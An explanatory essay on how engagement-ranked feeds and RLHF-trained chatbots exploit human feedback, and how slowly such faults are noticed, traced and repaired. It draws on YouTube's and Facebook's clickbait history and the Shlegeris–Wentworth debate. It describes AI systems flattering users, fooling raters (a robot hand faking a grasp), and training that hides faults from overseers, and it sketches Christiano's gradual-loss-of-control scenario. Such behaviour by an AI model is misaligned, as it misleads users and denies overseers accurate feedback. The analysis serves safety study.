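# Engagement-driven recommender systems as a precedent for slow detection of exploited human feedback

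## What does it mean for a system to exploit human feedback?

Recommender systems are programs that choose and order the items each user sees on a social network, a video site or an online shop. The large ones mostly learn from users' behaviour. They predict how a person will respond to each item and put the items with the best predicted responses at the top. Chatbots such as ChatGPT also learn from people, because their developers adjust the underlying language models (programs that generate text) towards answers that people rate highly. In both cases, human reactions supply a score, and an automated procedure searches for whatever raises it.

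A system trained on human feedback learns to produce whatever gets clicks or approval. Usually that is something people are glad to have, but it can also be a lurid thumbnail or a flattering answer, which works on people without doing them any good. Chatbots have had mass audiences only since the end of 2022, which is a short record for judging whether users notice when a system learns to win approval by the wrong means. Social media feeds have a longer record. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that platforms began to make recommendation algorithms a key part of their products in the 2010s.

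### How a recommender ranks a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic design that most commercial recommenders share. Moderators and their software remove items that break the platform's rules, and the remaining items form a pool. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough program picks a few hundred to a few thousand items that might suit that person at that moment, from a pool that may hold billions. A slower model then scores each of these candidates, and the top-scoring ones become the feed, often after a final reordering that keeps one topic or source from filling the screen.

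The score mostly reflects predicted engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that its operators take to correlate with value to somebody: clicks, viewing time, comments, shares, return visits. In its generic form the score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(u,i)$$

Here $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will take action $k$ (such as a like or a comment) on item $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives to that action. A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities from records of past behaviour. According to Narayanan, it essentially relies on how similar users engaged with similar posts. People either set the weights themselves or choose a target and use a tuning procedure to set them.

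The formula is still in use. In the late stage of ranking Instagram's main feed, Meta scores a few hundred candidates per request with a weighted sum of engagement predictions, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An automated search tunes the weights against a few top-level metrics. The code that X, formerly Twitter, released in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

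Twitter published its ranking formula in March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites a former Facebook data scientist's reading of it, in which a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. The example below uses only those three weights, with invented probabilities, to show their effect. Two posts compete for the top of someone's feed. One explains how to claim a tax refund, and the other sneers at everyone who lives in a certain city.

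| Post | Like (weight 0.5) | Retweet (weight 1) | Reply (weight 27) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-refund guide | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| Sneer at a city | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.1105 |

The guide draws more reactions in total, 11 per thousand viewers against 8. The sneer still scores more than three times as high, because four viewers in a thousand will argue with it. Had a reply counted for no more than a like, the guide would have won by 0.0065 to 0.0045. Nothing in the sum separates a reply that says thank you from one that says go to hell. (Twitter's full formula did include a counterweight. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan points out that it put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet".)

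The platform then logs what users do as they scroll, and engineers retrain the prediction model on the new logs, completing the feedback loop. People who post for a living track how their posts perform and make more of what spread widely. Narayanan suggests that a post only 10% more engaging than another can end up with a hundred times the reach once these differences have compounded.

### How human judgments train a chatbot

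The corresponding procedure for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. First, a model that has already learned to produce text generates answers, and people judge them, typically by picking the better of two. Next, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate those judgments so that it can score any number of new answers without a human. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers repeat the cycle with new answers and judgments.

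The arithmetic of the last two steps matters, because it can turn a slight lean among the judges into a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work it out for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or their interests. In the commonest kind of reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards fixes the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

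$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that judges prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects it in 60% of comparisons. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Idealised training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. If the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training, it will agree 27% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 66% of the time at $\beta=5$. These illustrative figures assume that all agreeing answers earn the same reward. The general theorem is that agreement rises exactly when agreeing is positively correlated with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ across the original model's answers. If judges instead preferred correction in 60% of comparisons, training would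 push the model towards correction just as strongly. If the original model almost never agreed with the false belief, the same training would have little agreement to amplify.

So it matters a lot who the judges are. Some are paid raters recruited and instructed by a company or its contractor. Casper and colleagues note that raters often earn a fixed amount per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. Others are end users, who rate answers to their own questions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and get no instructions. A company can use both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several reward signals with different weights, covering among other things whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The ChatGPT update that the company withdrew in April 2025 had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down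 ratings.

Human raters' overall preference for agreeable answers is modest, and it varies between groups. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons. For each, it calculated a gap, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers who judged as if they had written the requests themselves, 8.6 among visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people vote between two models' answers), and 1.5 among annotators in five countries, whose collection was designed to capture diverse values. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the correct response. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap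 was 23.4 points among the Arena's visitors, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and minus 2.3 among the five-country annotators.

A language model did the grading in that study, though it matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of a test set. The results are evidence against the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like flattery. The feedback could still be harmful, because Shapira and colleagues argue that strong optimisation amplifies even a small bias towards agreement, provided that the bias exists in cases where agreement is wrong.

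### Proxies, and what it takes to exploit one

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want. A platform may want to keep people happy for years, but it can't use that goal directly to choose which post to show someone next. It needs a proxy such as engagement, because every post yields some engagement data within seconds. Stray and colleagues think that most metrics are proxies, and that even a good one changes its meaning once decisions depend on it. In their example, teachers start teaching to the test when marks decide who moves up a year. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law.

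Every recommender and every RLHF-trained model therefore optimises a proxy, and a proxy can differ from its target simply because of noise. Feedback exploitation is a narrower problem, in which a system raises its feedback score by acting on weaknesses in how people respond, without giving them more of what they would endorse. The weakness may be an impulse, a shortage of time, or a blind spot.

Narayanan gives the example of online ads that show pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any ad, so if one viewer in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity, the click-through rate looks good and the ad engine shows the picture to more people, without anyone having decided that disgust sells. The click-through rate doesn't count the viewers who recoil and hit the back button. Casper and colleagues recount a clearer example from robotics, where no profit motive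 was involved. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. The people approved because they couldn't tell this from a real grasp.

Neither system had a concept of deceiving anyone, and the robot's makers wanted the opposite of what they got. An optimiser keeps whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the judges fail to see what is wrong with it. Intent may also be present. Advertisers learned to exploit click-through rates on purpose, and Narayanan regards the platforms' reliance on quick, automatic reactions as entirely deliberate. But looking for intent is a poor way to find out whether an exploit exists. An investigator who searches a company for the person who chose to promote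 disgust may find no such person, even though the fungus is still on the page.

It is harder to tell an exploit from a user getting what they want. Somebody who watches football clips all evening, and would say the next morning that the evening was well spent, has not been exploited, however high the clips scored. Twitter made a similar claim about its ranked timeline on the blog of TensorFlow (2019), a machine-learning software library. It wrote that both its metrics and its user surveys showed that people were more satisfied when it put the best tweets first. Twitter was judging its own product, but the claim is not absurd, and anyone who thinks every popular feed exploits its users has to explain why it is wrong.

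The definition depends on what users would endorse, and behaviour alone is weak evidence of that. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that they enjoy in the moment and regret later. In the logs, the regretted minutes look exactly like the football fan's. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a survey, a complaint or a deliberate choice. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) tried this on Twitter with millions of users. It treated a click on "See less often" as a sign that the user did not value a tweet, and used those clicks to infer how much other behaviours reveal about value. It found that a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. Three years later, the published formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. The two results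 don't strictly contradict each other, because a weight may also compensate for how rarely people take an action, or serve some purpose other than value to the reader. Still, it is hard to read the formula as a measure of what readers would endorse.

For chatbots, Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the corresponding distinction by whether the agreement is valid. A model can rightly agree with a sound claim or respect a real preference, but it fails when it agrees in a situation that calls for correction. This test works well for facts but is less clear for matters of taste and how people should run their lives, where critics can easily label any pleasure they dislike an exploit.

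### Four dates for one fault

Suppose a delivery firm starts paying drivers a bonus in January for each parcel they mark as delivered. By March customers are complaining about parcels left in the rain or at the wrong house. In June a clerk at one depot checks the complaints against the pay records and sees that the complaints began with the bonus. Management blames thieves and bad addresses until the following January, when it concedes that the clerk was right. It changes the bonus that May.

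A detection lag is the time from the start of an exploit to one of four stages. The firm took two months to reach *noticing*, when someone sees that something is wrong, and five to reach *attribution*, when someone traces the trouble to the system that is optimising the score. *Acceptance*, when those responsible or the wider public agree, took twelve months, and *repair*, when the system changes, took sixteen. A detection lag therefore means little unless the stage is named. Facebook and its critics could both have their dates right and still disagree about whether the company was slow to find the fault in the weights it gave to comments and reshares, because they could be measuring to different stages.

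The stages may be far apart, and some may never happen. A firm can repair a fault without admitting that it existed, and people can notice a problem for years while blaming the wrong cause. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many ChatGPT users who wrote about its flattery attributed it to a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, while some blamed the users themselves. Only about 0.05% of the discussion named RLHF as the main cause. That percentage partly reflects how many people know the term, and the suspicion about business motives may be partly right. But a user who believes the company chose the flattery will complain about the company's motives, and that complaint won't help an engineer trace the problem to the reward signal.

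## Why do some expect such exploits to be noticed in use, and others not?

In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two researchers disagreed about whether the public would notice the faults of systems trained with RLHF. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had written a LessWrong post about takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI might go from merely useful to powerful enough to escape human control. He argued that if this happens slowly, many of the problems will first appear in systems too weak to do much harm, and companies will work on them for their own reasons. Researchers who worry about catastrophe could then concentrate on the problems companies were likely to neglect. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, replied that the danger might never look much more obvious than it already did, because developers would by default train their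 systems to conceal problems, and he gave RLHF as an example.

Both men then turned to Facebook's feed, and they drew opposite lessons from it.

### Shlegeris's argument

Shlegeris expected people to find it "pretty obvious" that RLHF produces somewhat misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue something other than what people want, once the public used them widely. Most machine-learning researchers, he thought, already agreed that Facebook's feed was optimising for clicks in a way that people were somewhat unhappy about. They had reached that view largely by using Facebook. His argument runs roughly as follows:

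1. People who use a system regularly notice when it pursues something slightly different from what they want, as machine-learning researchers did with Facebook's feed.
2. Systems trained with RLHF will also pursue something slightly different from what people want.
3. The public will use these systems a great deal.
4. So people will find the misalignment obvious.

The weakness in expecting users to notice such exploits is that the expectation draws on the experience of people like machine-learning researchers. When a feed annoys them, they can trace the problem to its cause because they already know that a model ranks the feed by predicted engagement. Most users notice the annoyance but lack that knowledge. Many of the ChatGPT users who complained of flattery, for example, attributed it to a business decision.

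The argument is stronger if a few informed users are enough. If one user in ten thousand can recognise a fault and explain where it comes from, a product with a hundred million users has ten thousand such people, and they can tell everyone else. They don't have to run into the fault themselves, because other users post examples. But the fault must still leave some sign that one person can see in a single feed or conversation.

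Shlegeris's conclusion is also fairly modest. He expected people to notice "slight misalignment" and take the larger risk more seriously as a result. One notorious fault might be enough to cause this, even if many others went unnoticed.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth accepted that users would notice some faults. His complaint was that Shlegeris had stopped the story too early. Unhappy customers are bad for business, so the company changes its system until they stop being unhappy, and nothing in that process removes the faults they never saw. Put as premises and a conclusion:

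1. A company repairs a fault when customers, or other people with some power over it, can see the fault and trace it to the product.
2. It has no comparable incentive to repair a fault that nobody sees or traces.
3. Some faults are of that hidden kind.
4. So as the company keeps making repairs, hidden faults make up more and more of what remains, and a product that draws few complaints may still have plenty wrong with it.

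Suppose a feed has ten equally harmful faults. Users can see six of them and complain equally about each. If the company repairs five of those six, complaints fall by 83% but harm falls by only half, so a manager who goes by complaints will think the job is nearly done.

The first two premises are open to doubt. People may dislike a feed but keep using it because their friends are there, so the company can leave even a glaring fault unfixed. Companies also have reasons to look for faults that no customer has reported. A long experiment might show that a feature slowly drives people away, even if none of them could say why. Wentworth's argument holds only if such investigations are rare or miss many faults.

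His argument applies more directly to RLHF than to feeds, because in RLHF the filtering happens during training, so the model learns to avoid only the faults that raters see, as the simulated robot hand did. Wentworth said later in the discussion that avoiding actions people label as bad is not quite the same as avoiding bad actions. Researchers have since tested whether language models, too, can mislead their raters.

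The two positions are more compatible than they look, because the public could find it obvious that chatbots flatter people and still be unaware of some other exploit. Shlegeris and Wentworth disagree about how a visible fault changes people's beliefs. Shlegeris sees it as a sample of what can go wrong, which makes people more worried about other faults. Wentworth expects the company to repair it, after which the product looks fine again. Shlegeris made a partial concession elsewhere in the discussion, where he favoured research on overseeing AI in tasks that people find hard to check because he expected machine-learning researchers in general to put that work off.

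### Clickbait, echo chambers and hidden faults

Wentworth's examples differ in who can see the fault. Users can see it in clickbait, because they click on a promising headline, find nothing behind it and feel cheated. Wentworth said from memory, without giving dates, that Facebook had moved to a less click-centred metric a few years earlier, as one would expect from his argument.

Echo chambers are harder to notice from the inside, because people whose feeds contain only views they share find those feeds sensible and have no reason to complain. Wentworth thought this made the problem more stable, since affected customers don't report it to the company. But other people can see that something has gone wrong, and he thought Facebook had changed its metrics under pressure from them.

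Those other people don't see anyone else's feed, a problem Wentworth didn't discuss. They infer what is in it from things like what a brother-in-law says at dinner, so they may be right that he has become more extreme but wrong about the cause. *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) argues that beliefs would plausibly have polarised a great deal without ranking algorithms, because people look for evidence that supports what they already want to believe. If so, echo chambers are partly a case of people noticing a real problem but attributing too much of it to the feed.

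Wentworth thought the real problems were the ones people don't notice at all, or don't know to attribute to the feed. He treated these together, but only the second kind will leave complaints on record. In those complaints, people will blame something else, as the delivery firm's managers blamed thieves for the missing parcels.

It is hard to trace a fault to a feed, even for people who suspect it. In the discussion under Clarke (2020), *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, one participant compared Facebook's algorithm with a newspaper editor. He argued that it is easier to work out why an editor put a story on the front page, partly because somebody can ask the editor. Asking a ranking model the same question would not produce a useful answer.

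### Can anyone test a claim about hidden faults?

Wentworth admitted that there was no widely recognised example of a hidden fault in Facebook's feed. He didn't expect one soon, because most people don't notice such faults, but he would have been surprised if the feed had none.

This claim can sound untestable, and it is if it means that some faults will stay hidden forever, because anyone who produced an example would have uncovered the fault. His explanation for the missing examples is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that hidden faults exist, because examples would also be missing if the feed had no hidden faults.

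Researchers can test the claim that, at any given time, a widely used product has serious faults that its users haven't noticed but another method would reveal. One such method is an experiment. *Does diverse news decrease polarization* points out that Facebook could randomly change some users' feeds and then survey their political attitudes, which can expose an effect that nobody would have noticed in themselves. Developers can also plant a known fault in a product and count how many users report it. Historians can look for past faults that a company's staff found in its data before the public knew of them. Each such case would show that a fault was hidden from customers for a while, and Wentworth's argument requires little more than that.

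If repeated searches of this kind found nothing serious, his claim would become less plausible, especially if the searches were likely to detect a fault of the size he has in mind.

Wentworth also suspected that repairs create new and subtler faults. He gave the example of Facebook responding to misinformation by promoting official sources, which he said were often wrong themselves. In his account, an error that nearly everybody shares is harder to see than one confined to a faction. This goes further than his main argument, which only requires that repairs leave hidden faults in place. A plausible mechanism is that when a company blocks one easy way of raising the score, the optimiser will tend towards the next easiest, which the company will block only if somebody sees it. But Wentworth's example doesn't show this happening. By his account, Facebook itself chose to promote official sources,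 and he gave no evidence that a ranking system had learned a subtler exploit in response.

### Christiano's slower failure

Three years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which people sense that something is wrong but still fail to correct it. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is harder to use when the goal is to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

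Measurable goals then gradually displace the things they stood for. In one of Christiano's examples, law enforcement reduces complaints and makes people report feeling safer, at first perhaps through better policing, but eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Once the number of complaints is itself a target, an optimiser can lower it without repairing anything. This is worse than the situation Wentworth describes, in which a company at least learns of the faults people can see through their complaints.

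Christiano expects people to cope for a while by recognising the problems, choosing better proxies and adding restrictions. He thinks this work will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error to pursue measurable goals. He doubts that there will be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. He expects many people to have a vague sense that something is wrong, while others point out, correctly, that everyone is getting richer. Clarke gives this genuine ambiguity as one reason a society might be unable to change course. Another is competition, since anyone who gives up a measurable advantage for a vaguer good may lose out to rivals who don't.

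The failure Christiano describes happens mostly after people notice that something is wrong, when they can't agree on what is causing it or whether it is bad on balance.

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, the forum user grue_slinky objected to this account, arguing that people usually apply a new method too widely but quickly notice where it fails and stop using it there. The critique gives the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving a certain class of optimization problems, in the late 1940s. He later used it to plan his diet and told his wife he would eat whatever the computer's menu listed. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he gave up and relied on common sense. grue_slinky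 also found no particular evidence, as the 2010s ended, that the failure Christiano described had begun.

A reader replied that Dantzig's algorithm only made recommendations, which people could ignore, so trying it out carried almost no risk. Newer learning systems, the reader said, have to act on the world before anyone learns much about their behaviour, and they make subtler mistakes. As evidence, the reader cited social media and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks will change people to make them more predictable.

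The reply answers the vinegar example well. Dantzig noticed the fault because the menu was absurd and he could read it before eating from it. A feed that wastes ten minutes of someone's evening shows them nothing so obviously wrong. The reply is weaker as evidence that the failure had begun, because Russell was describing what such an algorithm's objective would favor, not measuring what the algorithm did. If he is right, though, the fault would be very hard to notice, since a person whose tastes have shifted to suit the feed will like it.

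Christiano would not treat the feed as a full example of his scenario. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, he wrote that Facebook's feed steers the world towards polarisation about as much as a toaster steers it towards toast. By steering he meant choosing actions for their long-term consequences, and the feed does not choose posts in order to polarise people. He thought A/B testing came much closer to steering, because a company running these tests across more users and over longer periods would push the world towards whatever the tests selected for. The history of feeds can therefore test only the early part of his account, in which people still recognise faults and choose better proxies.

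### What each view predicts about feeds

None of the three wrote down detailed predictions about the history of recommender systems. The ones below follow from their arguments.

| | What the history should contain | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Users notice faults early, and people who know how feeds work soon trace them to the ranking | Serious faults that came to light only through company data, experiments or leaks, years after they began |
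| Wentworth | Companies repair clickbait fairly soon, echo chambers later and under outside pressure, and hidden faults hardly ever | Visible faults that lasted for years despite complaints, or repairs to faults that no outsider had noticed |
| Christiano | Repairs work for a time, while the metrics rise and people argue over whether anything is wrong | Early agreement about the cause, followed by a repair that lasts |

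Evidence against Wentworth's view wouldn't necessarily support Shlegeris's. If a company left clickbait in place for years while users complained about it, then Wentworth was too optimistic about visible faults. Shlegeris would be right that people notice, but their noticing would be less useful than he hoped.

The other participants in the 2022 discussion also disagreed about how long acceptance takes. One pointed out that evolution and plate tectonics took decades to be accepted. Another example was bias in machine learning, which had become more or less a consensus concern in about five years. But one commenter objected that agreeing a problem exists is a low bar, and the field still had few established practices for dealing with bias.

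Historical evidence on this question is biased towards fast detection, because it includes only faults that somebody found. Suppose ten faults began in 2016, and people need one year to notice five of them and twenty years to notice the rest. A historian writing in 2026 would find only the first five, each noticed within a year, and would conclude that users notice faults quickly.

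## How long did the faults of clicks and watch time take to be recognised?

In early 2011, YouTube's recommender chose videos to maximise clicks. In March 2012 the company switched its target to watch time, the minutes people spend viewing. Both targets ended up rewarding videos that did viewers little good. YouTube replaced clicks about a year after it began using machine learning to maximise them, but it took nearly seven years to make its best-known correction to watch time. Wentworth's argument suggests this is because clickbait annoys people, so a company learns about it and acts, while a video that misleads someone for an hour may leave them satisfied.

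### Misleading thumbnails on YouTube

YouTube's first recommendations, in 2008, were a single page of popular videos, and few people watched what it recommended, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a history written for YouTube by Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who later ran the system. When Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, the team cared most about the number of views, and its engineers had used machine learning to maximise clicks, which sharply increased the view count. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which draws on an interview with Goodrow, describes what happened next.

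Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on an enticing thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about it. They would then try another video, which might be no better. The system counted every click as a success, so a viewer who needed six attempts to find the fight added six times as much to the score as one who found it at once. The system exploited the fact that people have to choose a video before they have seen it.

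Goodrow's team noticed the problem when it studied users' behaviour and saw them hopping from one video to the next. It identified the cause within months. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay that draws on the investor John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, quotes a September 2011 email in which Goodrow, who had joined the team that February, proposed to YouTube's leaders that watch time be the goal.

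YouTube made the repair on 15 March 2012. Daily views fell by about 20%. Goodrow told Business Insider that he wavered between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and were watching for longer. Some makers of the misleading videos phoned to say the site must be broken. One had quit his job to make them and no longer knew how he would pay his mortgage.

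YouTube accepted the fault in public in a blog post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, which appeared in August 2012. It explained that the site had been designed to drive views and had therefore rewarded videos that attracted clicks over those that kept people watching. ("Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?")

Nearly all these dates and figures come from Goodrow or his employer, most of them years after the event. The starting date is also uncertain. YouTube had ranked videos by popularity before it used machine learning to maximise clicks, so misleading thumbnails may have attracted views long before 2011. Counting from February 2011, attributing the fault took seven months and repairing it took thirteen, but an earlier start would make both lags longer.

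Goodrow also says his team learned from the logs that viewers were frustrated, because they were abandoning one video after another. A YouTube post of January 2019 likewise recalled that viewers had been getting frustrated with clickbait "a few years ago". But the complaints Goodrow remembers came from people who had benefited from the fault. Viewers could reveal the fault through their behaviour, without complaining or knowing that a recommender existed or what it was maximising.

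The fix was also good for YouTube's business. YouTube lost a fifth of its views in a day, but those views were worth little. Business Insider and the 2012 post both point out that people who watch for longer see more advertisements.

### Clickbait on Facebook

Facebook had a similar fault and took longer to deal with it. It acted first against posts that beg for likes, and four months later, on 25 August 2014, against clickbait, according to The Next Web's *Facebook cleans up News Feed by reducing click-bait headlines* (2014). Facebook's announcement, *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), described a loop in which headlines that withhold information get many clicks, and posts with many clicks appear higher in the feed and reach more people.

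Facebook cited a survey in which people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. Since it couldn't survey everyone about every headline, it looked for signs of disappointment in what people did after a click. If they came straight back from the linked page, they had probably not found what they wanted. Facebook also counted it against a link if many people clicked on it but few then liked it or commented on it. Facebook was changing its proxy, much as YouTube had done two years earlier.

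The new proxy only identified pages that disappointed people at once. A gallery of forty celebrities who have aged badly, for example, can hold somebody for five minutes. Nieman Lab reported that the journalist John Herrman objected on the day of the announcement that time spent on a site favours much of what people in the media call clickbait.

Facebook tried again two years later, on 4 August 2016 (Ingram, 2016, *You'll Never Guess What Facebook Is Doing to Reduce Clickbait*). Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, wrote that the earlier change had helped, but that Pages still relied on clickbait and people still complained about it. This time Facebook judged headlines by their wording rather than waiting for readers to click. It classified tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld what a reader needed to know or exaggerated the story. (Their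 example of exaggeration was a headline saying that apples are bad for you, over an article about eating too many.) A program then learned which phrases were common in the bad headlines and rare in the rest, much as a spam filter does, and Facebook lowered the ranking of sites and Pages that kept using them.

In May 2017, *News feed FYI* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) announced three more updates against clickbait. Facebook had publicly accepted the fault nearly three years earlier. Users had reported it and the company knew which signal had caused it, but Facebook was still fixing it.

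Nobody outside the company can calculate the earlier lags from these posts, because they don't show when people began to complain. They also don't show how much clickbait remained after each change.

Facebook later had to act against what it called engagement bait, such as posts telling readers to "LIKE this if you're an Aries!", which a page on Facebook's *News Feed* describes as a way to take advantage of the ranking algorithm. This is weak evidence for Wentworth's suspicion that repairs produce subtler faults, because the trick isn't very subtle and is older than the repair. The 2014 change did make likes and comments count in a link's favour, but Facebook had already acted against begging for likes in April of that year.

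### How YouTube's model learned to predict viewing time

After YouTube changed its goal in 2012, its engineers had to build a model to optimise for the new one. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a later version, which went into use in 2015. In its ranking stage, a neural network scores each candidate video by its expected watch time.

It learns this with a small change to a standard method. Suppose that YouTube shows a video to viewers $N$ times and they click on it $k$ times. Ordinary logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, would learn the odds of a click: the number of clicks divided by the number of times nobody clicked, or $k/(N-k)$. YouTube's engineers instead gave each click a weight equal to the viewing time that followed, so a click that led to ten minutes of viewing counted ten times as much as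 one that led to a single minute. Each showing without a click kept a weight of one. The model then learns

$$\text{odds}=\frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}=\frac{E[T]}{1-P}\approx E[T]$$

Here $T_i$ is the viewing time after click $i$, $P=k/N$ is the share of showings that led to a click, and $E[T]$ is the average viewing time per showing, counting showings without a click as zero. People click on few of the videos YouTube offers them, so $P$ is small and the odds are close to the expected watch time.

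The figures below are invented. They compare three videos, each shown a thousand times.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in living room, with a thumbnail of a punch | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Guide to fixing a dripping tap | 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.21 |
| Film about a plot to poison the tap water | 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 1.28 |

Ranking by clicks would put the punch video first, but ranking by expected watch time puts it last because people leave after twelve seconds. This method defeats simple clickbait because each disappointed viewer adds almost nothing to the bad video's score and barely reduces the watch time the model predicts for better videos.

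But clicks still count, because if a new thumbnail doubles the number of people who click and they watch for as long as before, the score roughly doubles. In *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm*, Wilson analysed data that YouTube began giving to video makers in 2018 and found that click-through rate was by far the best predictor of whether a new video got views from the recommender. We would expect this from the formula, but it is only a correlation, and appealing videos may get more clicks and also be recommended more for other reasons.

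The film about the tap water is a harder problem. It scores six times as high as the repair guide, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether the water is safe. A gripping film about how reservoirs work would score just as well, so the scores don't reward falsehood in itself. But if it is easier to hold people for twenty minutes by inventing a plot than by explaining a reservoir, people who want views will invent plots.

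There was some early evidence that long viewing and satisfaction were different things. Park, Naaman and Berger (2016), in *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube*, analysed 1,125 random videos and 1,814 viewing sessions recorded from 158 volunteers. In both sets, people watched a larger share of a video when its comments were more negative. They also watched a larger share when it had more likes per view, so watch time partly reflected enjoyment too. The study can't show which caused which, and an angry comment may be aimed at another commenter rather than the video.

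### A billion hours a day

In 2012 YouTube also set itself the goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. According to Shortform's summary of Doerr's book, it reached the goal in October 2016, helped by about 150 changes that year that each raised watch time by only 0.2%. If the gains compounded, they came to about 35%. No viewer could have noticed any one of these changes, and each could look harmless in a short test. Shortform adds that the team sometimes gave up watch time for better videos, but never without calculating how much they would lose. In announcing that YouTube had reached the goal, Google (2017) presented watch time as a better sign than views of whether someone had "really enjoyed" a video.

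Some staff had doubts before then. By Goodrow's account, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages in 2015 and demoted them. Most of what outsiders know about the other warnings comes from *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (2019), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by the Daily Herald. Its reporter, Mark Bergen, spoke to more than twenty current and recent employees, most of them anonymously. Engineers called the fault "bad virality" and had argued for years over what to do with troubling videos that broke no rule.

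Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, was one of the few employees to speak under his own name. Before he left in 2016, he proposed that videos which came close to breaking the rules should stay on the site but not be recommended. He argued that bad actors learn where the line is and then get as close to it as they can. His proposal reached the head of YouTube policy, who turned it down.

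Zunger had clearly seen that recommendations were helping these videos spread, so the first stage and at least part of the second were complete by 2016. He blamed the people who made the videos as much as the target that rewarded them, which is reasonable but does not quite attribute the problem to watch time. Responsibility for the target was also hard to assign, because another part of the company chose the metric that the engineers worked to increase. When someone at a conference in March 2017 asked Paul Covington how engineers decide what to aim for, he replied that it was "kind of a product decision".

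The warnings continued, as Bloomberg reports:

- Three days after the US election of November 2016, an employee told a staff meeting that publishers such as Breitbart and Infowars dominated the most-watched election videos. People talked about it widely, but no immediate change of policy followed.
- In October 2017 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, proposed paying video makers by how much people watched and interacted with their videos. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan, partly because he feared that it would feed people more of what they already believed. (Another source said the plan was too complicated.)
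- In early 2018 an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement put it alongside music, sports and gaming. A person close to the executives did not recall seeing this.

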